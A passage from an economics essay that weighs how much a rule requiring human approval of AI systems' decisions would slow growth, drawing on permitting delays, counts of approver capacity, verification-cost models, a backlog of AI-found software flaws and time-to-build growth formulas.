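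The economy can grow faster than its electricity supply. American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, while the economy grew by about 40 percent. If AI mainly contributes better designs, software and medicine, output could rise a good deal before energy supply limited it.

Under full automation, energy supply could grow too fast to guarantee that approvers would have time to spare. It could grow at least as fast as China's did in its best years, and an economy running on today's solar panels could double about every three years even while people consumed part of its output. Binder's solar design, made for fast construction, would raise the limit much further. Much of the present wait for energy consists of studies, negotiations and permits, which people could decide to shorten without any new source of energy.

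## Regulatory clearance and other human decisions inside the delays

People who argue that human approval of AI decisions would add little delay list regulatory clearance among the limits on growth, along with experiments, construction and energy. But regulatory clearance is itself a kind of human approval. An official studies an application and says yes or no, roughly as someone would do with an AI system's decision under an approval rule. An argument based on permits that take years therefore relies partly on the slowness of one human decision to show that another would add little delay.

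While a zoning board spends six months on an application, someone else can approve the building's design without adding any delay. But this is true only as long as the board stays slow, and a board is easier to speed up than cell growth.

### Three kinds of delay

Some delays come from physical processes, such as the four weeks or so that concrete takes to reach its design strength. Others come from the limited supply of existing capital, such as laboratories, cranes and transformers. Trained workers belong in this second group, since robots could replace them under full automation. The remaining delays last until a person makes a decision.

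A wait counts as a human decision if it would vanish if the person deciding answered at once, with the same evidence they get now. Without the condition about evidence, nearly every drug trial would count as a decision, since a regulator could approve the drug without any trial. People do choose how much evidence to require, and they could settle for less, but the time it takes to collect that evidence then depends largely on nature.

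In a hypothetical wind farm project, ecologists count birds for 12 months, consultants spend eight months writing a report, an official takes four months to answer, and building takes a year. An instant answer from the official would save four of the 36 months. Under full automation, machines could write the report in days, but counting the birds would still take a year.

### Environmental review

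The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before they take them. Granting a permit can count as such an action, so private projects sometimes come under the law for minor reasons. *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, by the law professor Bagley (2026), gives the example of a developer who needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put soil in a wetland. The permit triggers the review. Agencies must consider the effects, but they don't have to choose the least harmful option.

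The most thorough kind of review is an environmental impact statement. For statements that agencies finished in 2024, the median time from announcement to final document was 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The decision then took a median of 2.8 months in the data since 2010. The official already has the finished study by then, so this is the clearest case of waiting for a decision. An instant answer would have cut the wait to the 30 days that federal regulations generally required. People chose that minimum too, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the government-wide regulations that contained it, though individual agencies have their own procedures.

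The causes of the other 2.2 years are harder to identify, because agencies don't consistently record when work on a statement stops, or whether the agency, the applicant or Congress caused the pause. The time needed to study rivers and wildlife probably explains less of the delay than one might expect, because the median fell by 17 months between 2019 and 2024 and they didn't become any quicker to study. Completion times also vary widely. Of 1,903 statements since 2010, agencies finished 118 within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

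California's experience suggests that how long a review takes depends partly on who decides. In 2007 its transportation department, Caltrans, began to take over the federal government's role in reviewing many road projects. The median time for a mid-level review, called an environmental assessment, fell from 54.1 months to 39.7. For full impact statements it fell from 193.9 months to 69.9, but the earlier figure comes from only five statements. Other things may also have changed over the nearly two decades the data cover.

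In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, Liscow (2025) reports that the average review takes over four years and that litigation takes a median of 18 months, even when the project's opponents lose. His average is well above the Council's median mainly because a few very long reviews pull it up. Most of the time in a lawsuit is spent waiting for a judge's decision, and the possibility of a lawsuit affects projects long before anyone sues. Bagley concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from what agencies and developers do to protect themselves in court, such as studying more alternatives than they need to. Liu finds that a history of litigation lengthens reviews of energy permits by 21 days on average, and by 206 days after negative rulings. Clear legal precedents shorten these delays.

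If opponents could challenge every approval in court, approvers would write long defensive reports too, and the approval rule would take up far more time than the decisions themselves. Bagley expects deadlines for agencies to achieve little, because agencies would still fear the courts.

Most projects never face a long environmental review or a lawsuit. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka, 2026) finds that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions fall into categories exempt from the longer reviews. The Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* reports that only 5 percent of wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement, and that opponents took 1.5 percent to court. A University of Utah review of about 40,000 Forest Service analyses traced most delays to causes other than regulation, and Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy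 Projects* also suggests that other obstacles may matter more.

Bagley, by contrast, sees strong support for the claim that federal permitting substantially hinders construction. The two sides disagree partly because statistics on finished reviews leave out projects that developers, expecting trouble, never proposed. Bagley grants that nobody can reliably estimate the size of the effect, partly because officials might carry out many of the same studies even if Congress repealed the laws. Full statements probably delay some of the largest projects considerably, but the time they take is a poor guide to how long an ordinary project waits.

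### Nuclear licenses and new drugs

Nobody can build a commercial reactor in the US without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, waited almost four years for theirs, which came in February 2012. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, so licensing took about a quarter of the time from application to operation. The NRC is now rewriting its rules as part of a push to approve new reactors within 18 months. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the rewriting to continue well into 2027, according to *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026).

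A shorter review could still take up a larger share of a project's total time. If robots could build a reactor in three years, an 18-month review would be a third of the project, a larger share than the four-year review took at Vogtle.

An instant answer from the FDA would save the 1.3 years that drug review takes on average, after 9.2 years of trials. The trial period also includes human decisions, since ethics committees have to approve protocols and companies have to decide whether to pay for the next stage, but the averages don't show how much time these decisions take.

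### When the answer is no

An instant decision doesn't help a developer whose project is refused. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that on November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states and sided against the industry in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to add a further review of industrial projects.

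Ohio held 21 of the votes. Most of the towns there were deciding whether to ban or heavily restrict large data centers, including those that use more than 25 megawatts. For comparison, one site under construction in Texas is planned for 6,400 megawatts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, describes a ban in Trenton that passed by 80 percent to 20. The ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Voters in Ashville, however, voted to block a campus that was already being built. Residents of Perry asked only for financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks.

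The test misses these votes because they are decisions rather than delays. It would also miss losses from an approval rule. If reviewers wrongly turn down 5 percent of good projects, the economy loses what those projects would have produced, however quickly the reviewers answer. Some refusals are worth the lost output. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that an organizer who went door to door in northern Florida kept hearing about utility bills and data centers. Higher bills are a real cost to the neighbors, even if the data center adds to GDP.

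On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, campaigned on a moratorium, which Texas would lift only after adopting new laws about property rights, air, water and electricity. Legislators have until their session closes in the middle of 2027 to adopt them, so developers could wait eight months or more only for a decision. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

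People who approve projects also have reasons to stall. Officials can lose their jobs for approving an unpopular project, as in Piqua, Ohio, where voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data center. Asking for another study is usually safer for them. Officials may also slow a project down because they dislike it. *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes ways political officials can delay or deny a project at each of five stages of permitting, from before the application to construction.

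### Questions on a building site

Private projects contain many smaller decisions. A contractor who finds that two drawings conflict, or that a pipe runs where a beam should go, sends the designers a request for information and may have to stop that part of the work until they answer. A 2013 study by the Navigant Construction Forum, a consulting firm's research group, covered 1,362 projects with about 800 requests each. The typical reply took 9.7 days. Answering took only about eight hours of work and cost $1,080 per request, according to a summary by Suprenant (2020). So for nearly nine of the 9.7 days, nobody was working on the request.

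Eight hundred waits of 9.7 days add up to 21 years, far longer than almost any building project takes, so most of the requests must overlap or concern work off the critical path. But if one request in 50 held up the whole project, and no two did so at the same time, those 16 waits would add five months.

More recently, *Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* analyzed 53,042 records of requests from 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand, about 316 per project. Large and complex projects tended to have more requests a day and slower replies. This suggests that reviewers will answer more slowly than they do today if AI makes projects larger and more complex.

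Building time therefore isn't purely physical either. Applied to all these waits, the test gives roughly this:

| Wait | Length | What an instant answer would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | 2.2 years (median, 2024) | Most of it |
| Decision after the statement | 2.8 months (median) | The 30 days then required |
| Lawsuit over a project | 18 months (median) | Time for both sides to make their case |
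| Nuclear license | 18 months (target) | Time for the company to answer questions |
| Drug trials | 9.2 years (average) | Nearly all of it |
| Drug review | 1.3 years (average) | Almost nothing |
| Contractor's question | 9.7 days (typical) | Nothing |
| Texas permit halt | Since September 2026 | Nothing |

Reviewers need time to read and think, so they often can't answer instantly. The table therefore shows the most time that faster decisions could save.

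### Do slow permits make approval cheap?

If a project sits for months because an official hasn't answered, human decisions are already holding back output. More of the official's time would increase output, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. Wright (2026) similarly argues that clean energy projects run late when agencies have more work than they can handle, even if every project eventually gets its permit. The Environmental Law Institute also blames agency capacity and poor coordination for much of the delay, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to pay for more capacity if it wants permitting done well. Since officials can't keep up with today's applications, these delays are not good evidence that people could also keep up with an AI system's decisions.

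Defenders of the approval rule can reasonably reply that companies would need permits under full automation too, unless lawmakers abolished them, so only the extra time the rule requires should count against it. The rule might add very little time if one decision can serve as both the permit and the approval. The official who spends four months on the wind farm's permit could approve the AI system's design in the same four months.

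Governments already combine reviews in this way. Several agencies often share one environmental impact statement, and between 2019 and 2024 agencies adopted another agency's statement 74 times. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support their license applications with test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the Pentagon (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*), so two agencies can rely on the same tests.

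This overlap has limits. An environmental review assesses a project's effects on its surroundings, and an official could do that well without noticing that the AI system had designed something its owners didn't want. Agencies also usually issue a permit once, before construction, but the system that runs the finished factory keeps making decisions for decades. Most software changes and business plans don't need clearance from any agency, so human approval of them can't be combined with an existing decision.

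The reply also changes the comparison, because full automation could include issuing permits. A government that let machines do everything else might let them issue permits too, and a rule requiring human approval would then preserve a delay that the government could otherwise have ended.

The wind farm project takes 28 months if a machine writes the report and a person issues the permit, and 24 months if a machine does both. A rule requiring human approval that relies on the same official adds no time to the first case, but it makes the project 17 percent longer than in the second, or 27 percent longer if robots can put up the turbines in three months.

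Which comparison is more realistic probably depends on the decision. Residents who have just voted to keep data centers out seem unlikely to let an AI decide whether one can be built. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. It is easier to imagine a government handing the technical parts of a reactor or drug review to an AI, especially if a rival country had already done so and was building faster.

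### Agencies that already use AI

Regulators have started to use AI to prepare their decisions. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says AI is taking months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The FDA announced in June 2025 that it had given its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarize reports of side effects and speed up reviews of trial protocols. People still make the decisions at both agencies, so this is tool AI, and an approval rule would allow it.

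So the rule would let AI do most of the work of a review, but a person would have to consent before the AI's answer took effect. The 2.8 months between an environmental impact statement and the decision are a rough estimate of how long people now take for that last step. The estimate may be too high, because officials can spend some of that time negotiating with other agencies or waiting for a politically convenient moment. They might do the same with an AI's recommendation.

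The 2.8 months officials take to decide is now about a tenth of the whole process. If AI cut the study to six months and officials still took 2.8 months, their decision would take up nearly a third of the process, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Deciding more at once can shorten the last step. In a tiered review, an agency studies a whole program first and then reviews each project under it more narrowly. Zapatka finds that a tiered impact statement takes less time than a standard one, although agencies rarely use tiered reviews for clean energy. With AI, a person could approve the general plan and a machine could check that each project fits it. Whether that satisfies the rule depends on whether the machine's check counts as a separate decision.

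### People as the bottleneck

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen expects human limits to matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he argues, the rate of approval rather than discovery would hold back medicine. The figures for drugs support this only if "approval" includes the trials, which take about seven times as long as the FDA's review. Besides regulation, Cowen mentions energy constraints, slow adopters and workers who hate AI.

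Cowen bases part of his case on the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his version, the worst performer sets the whole group's productivity, and when people work with AI, the worst performer will soon be the person. A common form of the model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and AI does nine of them at a quality of 0.9 while a person does the tenth. The nine AI tasks multiply to 0.39, so raising the quality of the person's work by 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the result. If AI became perfect, the same improvement would add 0.1, about two and a half times as much.

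Cowen's argument supports the first premise, that something would still cap growth. But it counts against the second, that people could approve every decision in time, because human approvers are among the bottlenecks he describes.

His forecast leaves more room for human approval than his reasoning does. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, partly because the slowest sectors, such as government and universities, tend to become a larger share of the economy, and partly because new technologies spread slowly. Electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread. At that pace, people would probably have time to approve many decisions. But he describes an economy in which people still do much of the work, so the forecast can't show that requiring approval would sacrifice little compared with full automation.

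Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, to set the pace of change. Two of them argued earlier for treating AI as an ordinary, if very important, technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Like Cowen, Kapoor and colleagues use drugs as an example. People who doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but ask whether testing could go faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulations.

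That also supports the first premise, but only while institutions stay as they are, and Kapoor and colleagues have just founded a research organization to help reform them. They don't argue that officials or managers have time to spare, so their argument doesn't support the second premise.

Their view also bears on the third premise, that approval would not slow the loosening of the limits. When the limit is a law or an agency's habits, people have to decide to change it anyway, so a rule about AI decisions wouldn't slow a legislature that votes to shorten drug trials. Replacing trials with simulations is different, because someone first has to develop simulations that predict what happens in patients. AI systems could do much of that research, and requiring them to wait for approval at every step could keep the slow trials in place longer.

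## How many decisions people can approve

The second premise of the reply is that people could approve every decision the rule covers in time. Counting gives a rough test of it. The number of approvals an economy needs in a year is

approvals needed = decisions per dollar of output × output

and the number that people can give is

approvals available = approvers × hours each works ÷ hours per decision

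Suppose the United States had ten million approvers, about 6 percent of its workers, who each spent 1,500 hours a year on approvals and 15 minutes on each decision. Each could approve 6,000 decisions a year, and together they could approve 60 billion. In a $30 trillion economy, that is one decision for every $500 of output, or 80 for a $40,000 car.

The answer is very different if we count actions instead of dollars. A million AI agents that each act every ten seconds, day and night, take about 3 trillion actions a year, about 50 times as many as the ten million approvers could consider. A million agents is also a small number, since this example has ten approvers for each one. So the second premise depends mostly on how much work each approval covers.

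### What one approval covers

If a person approves a day of an agent's work at a time, each approval covers 8,640 actions. A million agents then need 365 million approvals a year, which is 0.6 percent of what the ten million approvers could give. With more agents, each approval has to cover more work:

| Agents working around the clock | Work each approval must cover for people to keep up |
|---|---|
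| 1 million | 9 minutes |
| 10 million | 1.5 hours |
| 100 million | 15 hours |
| 1 billion | 6 days |

These figures leave approvers no slack, so each approval would have to cover more work than the table shows to keep answers quick.

The table also assumes that a larger decision still takes only 15 minutes to review, which is probably too optimistic. If review time grew in proportion to the size of the decision, making decisions larger would save no time. If a decision four times as large took only twice as long to review, approvers would get through twice as much work in the same hours. How fast review time grows with decision size could easily matter more than the number of approvers, but it is hard to measure and surely differs between fields.

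Some decisions need far more than 15 minutes. Designers spend about eight hours answering one question from a contractor. If every decision took that long, ten million people could make 1.9 billion decisions a year, or one for every $16,000 of output. If every decision covered $1 billion of output, the economy would need only 30,000 a year and the approvers could spend 500,000 hours on each, but decisions that large would leave more to the AI.

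Paying ten million approvers $100,000 a year each would also cost $1 trillion a year, or 3.3 percent of output, even if approval caused no delays. Under full automation, the economy would lose less than this, because machines would already be doing most of the other jobs these people might have had.

The count is right only if any approver can judge any decision, but experts in one field can't fill in for experts in another. Suppose the economy needs only 30 billion approvals a year, half of what its approvers could give. One percent of these, or 300 million, concern chemical plants, and only 10,000 people understand chemical plants well enough to judge them. Together they can make 60 million decisions a year, a fifth of what is needed. The backlog of chemical plant decisions would grow every year while half of all approval time went unused.

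### Catalini, Hui and Wu's two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues think that expertise of this kind is the binding constraint on growth. Their model compares two costs for each task. The first is

cost to automate = information in the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

where knowledge includes both public knowledge and a company's own data. This cost falls as computing power grows. The second is

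cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the result to show whether the work was good, and *S* is the checker's experience. For a compiler error *t* is milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage of a person who could do it. People check the result only if checking costs less than some budget *B*, which means that *t* has to be less than *BS*/*w*. More computing power eventually makes every task cheap enough to automate, but it doesn't change the limit on *t*. Machines could then do all the work, while people could afford to check only the part with quick enough results. Hiring novices doesn't help much, because an hour of checking is worth more from an experienced person, and experience takes years to build.

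Long waits in medicine and construction give people time to approve a decision, but those waits also mean that the approver may not learn for years whether the decision was good. Software produces results quickly, which makes decisions easier to check but leaves little time to check them.

Several of the model's assumptions may make people look scarcer than they are. The simplified version holds the wage and the checking budget fixed, though companies would presumably pay more for checking as AI's output became more valuable. Catalini and colleagues do say that liability and insurance could raise the budget. They also count any check that can be reduced to a measurement, such as running a test on a piece of code, as execution rather than verification. The remaining checks are work for people by definition, so it is less surprising that people are the constraint in the model.

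Companies could have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues expect this to give false confidence, because the two systems would tend to share blind spots. That seems plausible, but in their model they assume, rather than measure, how much the shared blind spots weaken the checking.

Catalini and colleagues write that realized value remains "strictly capped" by people's capacity to verify. Their production equations are less strict. They combine human judgment and machine work with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more verified machine work always adds output, even if the supply of human judgment stays fixed. Human checking binds in this model, but it doesn't set a ceiling. (Unchecked AI can do enough damage in the model to stop growth, but an approval rule is meant to keep unchecked work from taking effect.)

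Their prediction that automating junior jobs will leave fewer experts is still hard to check. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, points out that the decline would appear only when the people who weren't hired as juniors would have become senior. He finds no effect so far in data on entry-age employment and treats the prediction as untested.

### Binder's one task in 20

Binder thinks tasks reserved for people would hold growth back much less. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to the remaining one. At his top growth rate of one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years. If the economy reinvests only half its output and doubles every 20 months, it takes about seven years.

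The ten million approvers in the example are about one worker in 16, so Binder's argument fits them fairly well. If they are enough for today's economy, the whole workforce would be enough for an economy about 16 times as large. The economy might grow beyond that if it built the same factory many times, since approving the hundredth copy should take less work than approving the first.

Binder adds that people will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold. But a task can't be automated if the law reserves it for people.

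His argument also assumes that the freed workers could do the remaining work. A former truck driver can't learn to approve a chemical plant in a month, and training an engineer takes about four to seven years. Binder's arithmetic is good evidence that there would be enough people, but weaker evidence that enough of them would be experts. Catalini and colleagues would expect training to get harder, although they think AI could help by giving people realistic simulations to practice on. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly people can learn to judge unfamiliar work.

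### When human time becomes the scarce input

Scarce computing power currently limits how many agents there are for people to approve. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a short chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Garicano (2025) works out what happens when computing power is no longer scarce. He compares its supply with the number of problems worth solving.

While there are more problems than computers to work on them, computing power has a price, and people are valuable partly because their work saves computing power. Once there is more computing power than the problems can use, some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero. If AI can work without people, income then goes to whoever owns the problems. If every job needs a person at some step, for judgment, accountability or a physical act, human time becomes the bottleneck and all the income goes to labor.

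An approval rule would create that last situation by law. The reply therefore depends partly on the shortage of advanced chips, and a glut would make human time much scarcer. But Garicano's model assumes that every job needs its own human input. If one person could approve a thousand jobs at once, human time would become the bottleneck much later.

Garicano uses radiology as an example of AI that still needs a person. By 2017 some AI models beat radiologists on certain benchmarks, yet demand for radiologists and their wages are now at record highs. Garicano argues that a person stays in each job because real cases vary and somebody has to be liable. This fits the idea that required human work becomes valuable as machines improve, but one profession with strict licensing is weak evidence for it.

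The chapter also describes a cost that counting approvals leaves out. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can do, which includes verifying the result, and companies create such tasks only if this costs less than the AI's work is worth. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and the AI solves 80 percent of the problems it gets, so its work is worth 80 cents per problem on average. Companies keep creating tasks if preparing and checking each one costs 30 cents, but they stop if checking raises the cost to 90 cents.

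In the earlier example, 15 minutes of a $100,000-a-year approver's time costs about $17. No company would pay that for separate approval of a $5 job. Unless one approval could cover many small jobs, the rule would prevent a lot of them even if the approvers had spare time.

### A backlog of software flaws

Software is a good test of the second premise because physical limits there are weak. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to search for flaws in important software. By November 2, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source programs, according to the company's running count (Anthropic 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17 percent, and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

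The backlog is growing quickly. The models had found 26,153 possible flaws by early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so they have since found roughly 200 a day. Reviewers had finished 5,008 by August 26, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so they have since handled about 20 a day. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the other 31,590, even if the models found nothing new.

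Real flaws then have to wait for a fix. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 more fixes since September, compared with nearly 12,000 new findings.

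Maintainers are fixing flaws faster than those numbers suggest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws as patched, including some whose maintainers never answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Openwall (2026) records that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, by May 22. By November they had patched 12 percent of a much larger number.

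The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how many decisions people can approve, because a maintainer has to do much more than approve each fix. Luta Security, a consultancy, points out that someone has to write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything else, and that people still limit how fast this work gets done even when AI supplies the fix. The 20 reviews a day are closer to what an approval rule would require, since the reviewers mostly judge whether the AI is right.

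They show that human attention can be very scarce in one field while costing the economy little. If reviewing one flaw took a full eight-hour day, about 170 people could clear the backlog in a year. The difficulty is finding 170 people with the right skills and getting time from the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A company that owns its code and pays its staff can move faster. Anthropic says more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems have been fixed (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), although AI may have done much of that work.

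Anthropic has also started to let projects skip the human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that projects that sign up get reports straight from the models, because manual review takes time. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking to the maintainers, and gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't flaws. We can't estimate a general error rate from one program, and curl may be unusual because so many people have already searched it for flaws.

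### More papers to review

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a similar problem. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and asks for a video of an author explaining each paper.

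These rules ration reviewers' time, which is good evidence that the committee considers it scarce. They don't show that reviewers have fallen behind, and reviewers may use AI too. Conference reviewers are also mostly unpaid, so the doubling is weak evidence of how many people would review AI's work for a salary.

Gan finds that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Other factors, such as newer reviewers, could explain this, but it suggests that people can keep up with a growing number of decisions while giving each one less thought. A government that tracked only the number of approvals would miss this.

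Gan also has a formula for how much of a growing pile people can check. In the terms used here, and up to a maximum of 1, it is

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (approvals available ÷ approvals needed)

where *m* is the share that a mechanical test can check and "approvals needed" means the number if people had to check everything. With *m* at 0.2 and enough people for half the pile, 60 percent gets checked. If the pile doubles, the share falls to 40 percent. If *m* is 1, as for proofs in a language that a computer can check line by line, the share stays at 100 percent however large the pile gets.

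If an approval rule required a person's consent even for work that had passed such a test, *m* would legally be zero, no matter how much machines could check.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

AI seems to have needed much less human attention to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how AI translated about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read carefully. If the engineer had spent 15 minutes approving every ten lines, the approvals alone would have taken about nine years, at 1,500 working hours a year.

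So one person can direct a very large piece of work by making a few large decisions. A translation is close to the best case, though, because the engineer can run the old and new programs and compare them. Someone who approves a new product has nothing like the old program to compare it with. Nobody can tell from the speed of the port how many hidden mistakes it contains, and an engineer who knew the program less well might have needed much more time.

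AI research falls somewhere between the backlog and Bun. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The report says that parts of the work are becoming automated but that people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

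The 88 percent figure shows that people can still take part in most code changes at a leading laboratory. It doesn't show how long their part took, or whether the work would have gone faster without them. Steering a change can take much more effort than approving a finished one, so the figure doesn't measure the share of changes that need approval.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its growing capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless AI is speeding up many steps while people still determine the overall pace.

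## What approval costs when the physical limits loosen

Even if people can approve every AI decision today, they might not be able to in an economy that is much larger or builds things much faster. Approval might also slow the work that loosens the physical limits, contrary to the reply's third premise.

### When the slack runs out

In the earlier example, where the scarcest input determines output, approvals could support ten times as much output as experiments could, and loosening one limit only meant that the next one held output back. Under full automation, robots could expand laboratories, power plants and factories together. Approvals would then be the only one of the four inputs that machines can't supply, so they would eventually limit output.

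A tenfold slack lasts for 3.3 doublings of output, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That takes about 116 years at 2 percent growth, 3.3 years if output doubles every year, and less than seven weeks if it doubles every two weeks. Doubling the number of approvers allows only one more doubling of output, which adds 35 years at 2 percent growth and two weeks when output doubles every two weeks.

In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold even before robots start to build more robots, if AI only told human workers what to do. They reach this estimate by guessing that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and that twice as many people would do manual work. They are unsure of each figure.

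A government might get little warning that its approvers were running out of time. The queueing formula used earlier implies that approvers who are busy 10 percent of the time take about 1.1 times as long to answer as the review takes. After their workload doubles three times, they are busy 80 percent of the time and take five times as long as the review. After another quarter of a doubling, they take about 20 times as long. In an economy that doubles every year, that last change happens in three months.

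The slack would last much longer if each approval covered more work as the economy grew. Running out of it also matters only if nothing else stops growth first. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back, because they are a small share of the capital and companies could start more plants to offset long lead times. But even if the reader is right, an initial tenfold slack in approvals would run out before the fourth doubling.

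### Growth with a delay

Approval can slow growth even when people have plenty of time for it, because each answer still takes a while. A one-sector simplification of Binder's method shows by how much. Imagine an economy that makes only machines and uses all of them to make more machines. Without delays, its capital *K* grows at a rate *g*₀. Now suppose that every new machine stands idle for a time *d* until a person approves its use. Only machines that existed at time *t* − *d* are working at time *t*, so

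growth in *K* at time *t* = *g*₀ × *K*(*t* − *d*)

If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, then *K*(*t* − *d*) is smaller than *K*(*t*) by a factor of *e*^(−*gd*). Dividing both sides by *K*(*t*) gives

*g* = *g*₀ × *e*^(−*gd*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a faster-growing economy has more of its capital waiting at any moment. Economists call these "time-to-build" models. The survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a version with the same fixed delay, in which people also consume part of the output.

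If *g*₀ is 0.8 a year, close to Binder's estimate for factories that run day and night, and approval takes one month, the economy grows at about 0.75 a year. Substituting 0.75 for *g* on the right-hand side confirms this, since 0.8 × *e*^(−0.0625) is about 0.75. Growth is 6 percent lower than without the wait because about 6 percent of all machines are new and not yet approved. With a *g*₀ of 20, the same wait cuts growth to about 9.3, and more than half of all machines are waiting for approval.

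| Growth per year without approval | Doubling time | Growth lost to a one-day wait | One-week wait | One-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 0.2% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 4 months | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |
| 20 | 13 days | 5% | 25% | 54% |

Even the 6 percent loss adds up. After ten years, the economy that waits a month has about 38 percent less output than the one that doesn't, so it would be wrong to claim that approval reduces output only slightly. The economy that waits is still about 1,800 times its original size.

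The formula fits Binder's detailed model well. When all new capital waits a quarter of a year, the model with 398 sectors in *The AI Industrial Explosion* grows at 0.66 a year instead of 0.79, and the formula gives 0.67. The exact pattern of waits doesn't matter much either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a model in which waits vary around an average of 1/*η* years. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at

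*g* = (√(*η*² + 4*ηg*₀) − *η*)/2

With an average wait of one month, this again gives about 0.75 for a *g*₀ of 0.8, and 10.6 instead of 9.3 for a *g*₀ of 20. In this model, if the average wait equals the time capital takes to reproduce itself, growth falls to about 60 percent of its rate without the wait.

When construction is already slow, an extra month for approval reduces growth a little less, even if one wait follows the other, but most of the loss remains. If machines take three months to install, an economy with a *g*₀ of 0.8 grows at 0.68. Another month for approval lowers that to 0.65, a loss of 4.5 percent, compared with 6 percent without the installation delay.

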